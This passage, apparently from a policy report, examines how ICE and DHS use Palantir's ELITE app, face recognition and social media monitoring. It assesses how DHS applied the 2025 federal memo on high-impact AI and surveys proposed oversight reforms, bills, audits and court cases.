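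This last complaint matters for the purge because deleting Medicaid records requires knowing which records came from Medicaid. Palantir may have been able to tell even if ICE could not, since it could have kept the original files separate. But deleting an original file does not remove an address already copied into a profile or an officer's list of leads. At last report, the two sides were still disputing the order's scope. The Justice Department wanted Chhabria to widen it, potentially to all immigrants without some form of permanent status.

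Palantir's broader defense is that it is only a data processor. It also denies building a "master database", according to Documented. Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, has said that ImmigrationOS tracks border encounters and applications for asylum and benefits, the Inquirer reports. Palantir told employees in an internal message that the work was "critical to national security" and could make enforcement safer for everyone involved.

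Critics usually give the safety argument too little attention. An officer who knows who lives at an address is less likely to burst in on the wrong family. Software that searches many databases at once can expose nearly as much about a person as a master database would, so the denial that there is a master database may be accurate and still not answer the objection. A data processor that follows its customer's instructions does not protect people when the customer has data it should not have.

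After an exchange with Palantir, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, judged the company by its own human rights promises. EFF appreciated Palantir's respectful engagement and accepted that confidentiality limits what the company can say. It still called the decision to keep supplying ICE "indefensible" and said Palantir should end the contract. That conclusion rests mostly on how ICE conducts raids and detentions, so someone who thinks the raids are lawful could accept all of EFF's facts and see no reason to end the contract.

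### Protesters and critics

The free-speech objection is that ICE and other agencies use these tools to watch people for what they say. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that ICE asked contractors to monitor nine platforms in real time and log criticism every day. ICE then hired a company called Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million. YAC News is a small outlet, and Amivero's work may differ from what ICE requested. Still, a daily log of criticism seems unlikely to help ICE find people to deport.

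A lawsuit filed in July 2026 makes a related claim that DHS violated federal privacy law by secretly collecting personal data on people who document ICE operations, according to *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers* (Wilkins, 2026). The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, but it exempts authorized law enforcement activity. DHS is likely to rely on that exception.

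DHS justifies its monitoring on grounds of security and efficiency. Some of that is reasonable, since anyone can read public posts and an agency whose officers receive threats has to look for them. The American Immigration Council's *Mission Creep* objects that Homeland Security Investigations, which used to focus on cross-border threats, now cites domestic terrorism to monitor public protests. The strength of that objection depends on whom the agency watches, because following everyone who attended a march goes beyond the ordinary police work of following a person who has threatened an officer.

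Monitoring alone is difficult to challenge in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over an Army surveillance program merely because its existence discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a more concrete injury. A critic who is recorded in a log but suffers no other consequence may therefore have no First Amendment case.

Noncitizens are more exposed because the government can take away their right to stay. The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" program uses AI to scan social media for foreign nationals who appear to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, in order to revoke their visas. Freedom House's *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Is Built on AI Surveillance* describes the program as part of a wider effort whose stated goals include combating antisemitism and terrorism. Mackler calls the March 2025 arrest of Mahmoud Khalil,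 a pro-Palestinian activist at Columbia University, an early test of the program. His arrest is a weak example of software error because he was already prominent and officials hardly needed AI to find him. The danger of such an error is greater for an obscure student whose post a model misclassifies.

Toh and Ayoub's warning about sarcasm is relevant here because DHS has misread people even without AI. According to Just Security, DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis has a history of targeting Americans' political expression and misjudging what online posts mean. Customs and Border Protection, according to Mackler, uses an AI tool that scans online content for "sentiment and emotion" to generate leads. Such a tool could flag people for anger at ICE, which is also a political opinion.

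The government's remaining answer is that it uses the tools lawfully and that courts can correct it when it does not. In January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases, Hendrix reports. The list appeared in a detention case and does not show misuse of any AI tool. But such frequent violations make the agency's promise to use surveillance lawfully less credible.

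## What oversight exists, and what changes are proposed?

Courts usually step in after ICE has acted. The main rule meant to apply before an agency relies on a risky AI system is a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025.

### The April 2025 memorandum

The memorandum, M-25-21, replaced the Biden administration memo that Toh had criticized but kept the chief AI officers and a special process for risky systems, FedScoop reported. It also kept the agencies' AI governance boards and public inventories, according to Brookings. Friedler (2026), in a history of the two memos, traces both to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a Biden White House document that grew out of a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

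Under the 2025 memo, a system is high-impact AI if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". The memo presumes that some kinds of AI meet this test, including many law enforcement and biometric tools. Agency officials can override the presumption if they decide a particular tool does not fit the definition. Toh called the "principal basis" test highly subjective in 2024, and the new administration kept it in the 2025 memo.

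If the label stays, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely impact, and monitor it for harm. It must also train the staff who use the system, build in a fail-safe, offer a consistent way to appeal, and take feedback from users. The budget office gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to comply or "safely discontinue" the system. According to Global Government Forum's *Trump administration sets guardrails for AI use and acquisition within government agencies*, an agency must also stop using a system whose risks it cannot properly reduce.

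An agency can avoid these duties without changing the tool. Its chief AI officer can waive any of them, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). Pilot projects limited in scale and duration are exempt, although the agency is still supposed to apply the safeguards "where practicable". The simplest way to avoid the duties is to decide that the tool is not high-impact, and the agency makes that decision itself.

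### How DHS applied it

DHS published its first full inventory under the new memo on January 28, 2026. Hendrix counts 238 systems in it, of which DHS labeled 55 high-impact and 134 not high-impact. The memo presumes the other 49 to be high-impact, but DHS decided they were not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted only active systems and found 51, 108 and 46 in the same three categories. By either count, DHS overrode the presumption for about nine systems for every ten it labeled high-impact.

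That ratio does not prove that DHS abused the test, because the presumption is broad and covers some mundane biometric tools, such as one that checks whether an uploaded photo is good enough for a work permit card. But many of the exempted systems belong to ICE and Customs and Border Protection, whose work involves stops and arrests.

DHS did accept that Mobile Fortify, the face-recognition app, was high-impact. Agents had been using it since May 2025. Eight months later, according to FedScoop, ICE had not finished its impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. It also had no completed plan for monitoring harm, no adequate fail-safe and no way for people to appeal. The memo still allowed officers to use the app on the street in January because the deadline was more than two months away.

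DHS posted an update in July, months after the deadline. FedScoop reports that the update filled in most of the missing information about safeguards for high-impact systems, but it is unclear when the safeguards were in place. If a system lacked them on April 3 and had no waiver or exemption, DHS should have stopped using it. FedScoop's account of the update does not mention Mobile Fortify.

Some entries became less informative. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard details it had supplied. ICE's license plate reader became operational in September 2025. After using it for ten months, ICE moved it back to pilot status without explaining why and deleted its safeguard entries. Those entries had all read "in-progress", so the public lost little information, but the move to pilot status could exempt the tool from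 the minimum safeguards.

Other changes were improvements. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact, but DHS marked the required appeal process as not applicable. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave DHS credit for revising the inventory at all, but called the revisions "puzzling and uneven".

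The inventory is also useful only if DHS lists its systems, and DHS has left many out in the past. According to Lawfare, records released through a lawsuit show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed only 23. In February 2024, GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that DHS did not verify whether the systems it listed were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries it examined was not AI.

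### Is ELITE high-impact?

ELITE is one of the 49 systems DHS exempted. DHS reasoned that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format, and are not a principal basis for any significant decision.

According to officers' testimony in Oregon and internal material obtained by 404 Media, ICE uses the app to find places where many people it might detain could live. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues see a conflict between that use and the official classification. The Woodburn arrests may not be an example of this, but the broader account of how officers use the app is harder to dismiss because some of it is sworn testimony.

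The memo covers any "significant effect", and sending a team of agents to an apartment complex can affect everyone who lives there, including people with no immigration case. This weighs against an argument DHS could make, that choosing a neighborhood decides nothing about anyone's rights because an officer still needs legal grounds to stop or arrest a person.

A more technical defense is that the memo covers only AI, and ELITE's map may be ordinary software. The part of ELITE with the most serious consequences would then fall outside the memo. This defense is plausible but incomplete. If ELITE's language model supplies an address and agents go there because it is on the map, the model's output has helped determine where they go.

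Froude argues more broadly that people cannot review an AI output and then act as if it had not influenced them. Taken literally, this would make almost any search tool high-impact if an officer used it before an arrest. Froude's example of Anduril's border towers is more persuasive. DHS says the towers' software "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect", but agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts largely determine where they go.

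The same reasoning suggests testing ELITE by asking whether officers would have gone to the address or neighborhood without the app. DHS's classification is defensible if they usually had other good reasons to go, but not if the map was usually why they went. DHS could help settle this by publishing records of how officers choose locations, but neither it nor Palantir responded when Fortune (2026) asked how ICE uses ELITE.

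The label would have required DHS to test ELITE, and the results might have shown whether the Oregon officer was right that its leads were generally "not accurate". Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can challenge the classification.

### Privacy rules and access to ELITE

Some privacy rules apply whether or not a tool is high-impact. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, agencies that run a covered "matching program" need a formal data-sharing agreement. They must also notify people and let them verify the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of such an agreement for ELITE, which reportedly combines health department addresses with ICE's own data. They also found no sign that ICE had notified the people it targeted. They do not conclude that ICE broke the law, because the public record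 does not establish whether ELITE is a covered program.

The missing privacy impact assessment is a clearer failure. Agencies use these assessments to explain what personal data a system collects, why, and how they protect it. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published the assessment the law required for ELITE. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse and protecting privacy.

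DHS might reply that an older assessment already covers ELITE. Before ELITE existed, Toh's colleague Faiza Patel (2023) criticized that kind of reasoning in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to a Senate forum. She wrote that agencies too often skip a notice for a new application on the theory that an earlier notice covers it.

ICE also gave new employees access to ELITE before they passed background checks, according to Loftus. The agency had added more than 12,000 employees in an expedited hiring drive. Five ICE officials from different regions said that every deportation officer gets a phone with ELITE installed, and that officers with unfinished checks were still working in their areas, some nearly a year after being hired. DHS did not respond to a request for comment.

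Loftus does not report that any of these officers misused the app, and at least one of the sources is anonymous. But an unvetted officer could look up a former partner or sell an address, and a rule about principal bases would not prevent that. ICE could fix this without legislation by withholding access until a check is complete, though some new officers would start work later.

### What Toh proposes

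Toh has no known reform plan for ICE. Two suggestions in his 2024 work apply to it, although both predate the current memo.

The more ambitious proposal, from the Just Security article Toh probably co-wrote, is for Congress to put the safeguards into law, because the department's internal watchdogs had proved too weak to enforce such rules. One objection is that AI changes faster than statutes do. Another is that the policy has lasted better than critics might have expected, since the Trump administration kept most of it.

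DHS's record since then supports Toh's proposal but suggests that legislation would need to do more than copy the memo. The safeguards formally remained, but DHS avoided many of them through its own classifications. A law with the same "principal basis" test would let DHS keep doing so unless the law also allowed a court or an outside body to review the agency's decision.

His other suggestion, from the Federal News Network interview, was that agencies in a hurry do a short impact assessment first and a fuller one later. This would address waivers that let an agency skip the assessment, and DHS's chief AI officer could adopt it without waiting for Congress. It also addresses the usual complaint that safeguards delay urgent work. But agencies might never finish the fuller assessment. Mobile Fortify's was still unfinished after eight months of use, so the idea needs a firm deadline and a rule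 that an agency must switch the tool off if it misses that deadline.

### What the Brennan Center proposes

His Brennan Center colleagues Patel and Spencer Reynolds made more specific proposals for DHS in Just Security in May 2024. They designed the proposals for the Biden memo and addressed them to Alejandro Mayorkas, then the DHS secretary. Most still make sense because the 2025 memo kept the waivers, inventories and chief AI officers.

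Patel's Senate statement gives evidence for their first proposal, to keep AI out of unproven screening and social media monitoring programs. A 2016 DHS brief found that checking refugees' social media "did not yield clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even for applicants whom other checks had flagged. Officials who used social media to vet visa applicants later concluded that it added "no value". DHS could object that better software might fix these programs. A small, time-limited pilot could test that, but the department would have to be willing to end it if it failed.

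Patel and Reynolds would allow no waivers for new technology and only temporary ones for systems already in use, each with a concrete plan for meeting the rules. The secretary could order this. If DHS applied the change to its intelligence office, it would also answer Toh and Ayoub's complaint that officials can renew national security waivers every year without limit. Critics would say that an emergency may require a new tool at once, and Toh's short assessment seems to handle that case better than a complete ban on waivers. Stricter waiver rules would not have changed ELITE's status, because DHS exempted it by classification. Patel and Reynolds also urged "utmost caution" in classification decisions.

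Patel and Reynolds want the inventory to include every AI system DHS uses and to explain how each one works, whom it targets, its legal basis and its risks. DHS can make these changes itself. The usual objection is that disclosure would help people evade enforcement. Patel and Reynolds reply that privacy documents already describe many of these systems, and that some local laws make police departments disclose their surveillance technology. Their reply is convincing for a general description of a tool, but less convincing for the exact weights in a risk score, because people who knew them might learn to manipulate the score.

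Their last main proposal is a chief AI officer who has enough staff and does not also serve as chief information officer. They feared that delivering technology would crowd out checking it. The secretary can separate the jobs, but Congress would have to fund the staff. A separate officer would still answer to the secretary and might know less about what the technical teams were building.

Patel goes further in a 2023 statement, written while the Biden rules were still a draft. Patel asks Congress to expand the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programs, or to create a similar body for AI. Patel also asks for privacy legislation that covers the data agencies get from third parties, and for better ways to challenge decisions made with AI. An independent body would address the main weakness in the current system, that DHS judges its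 own tools. But advice alone might not be enough if DHS could ignore it.

### Bills, audits and court cases

Congress has made none of these changes. A bill from Senator Ed Markey would ban DHS and ICE from using facial recognition inside the United States, according to the American Immigration Council. It would stop Mobile Fortify but would not affect ELITE, which uses addresses. There is no known vote on the bill. In June 2026, the University of Michigan concluded that federal bills and open letters had brought no meaningful change, while state lawmakers had made some progress in limiting license plate cameras and data sharing with ICE.

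Human Rights Watch calls the July 2026 hearing on ICE technology a "shadow hearing", meaning it was not an official committee proceeding. Its organizers could collect testimony but could not force DHS or Palantir to appear.

Auditors have more access, but they mostly make recommendations. According to Biometric Update, an inspector general's audit found weaknesses in how DHS carried out its AI strategy, oversaw its systems and reported on them. The audit covered DHS's management of AI in general, and there is no known inspector general finding on ELITE's classification.

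Court orders are binding, but the existing ones deal with narrower questions. The Oregon case concerns arrests without a warrant, and the Medicaid case concerns which records ICE may receive. Neither is known to have led to an order requiring DHS to reclassify ELITE or publish its privacy assessment. Just Futures Law's suit for ELITE records could reveal more about how ICE uses the app, much as earlier litigation revealed the tools missing from the 2024 inventory. If the suit succeeds, DHS would have to release documents but could keep using ELITE as before.
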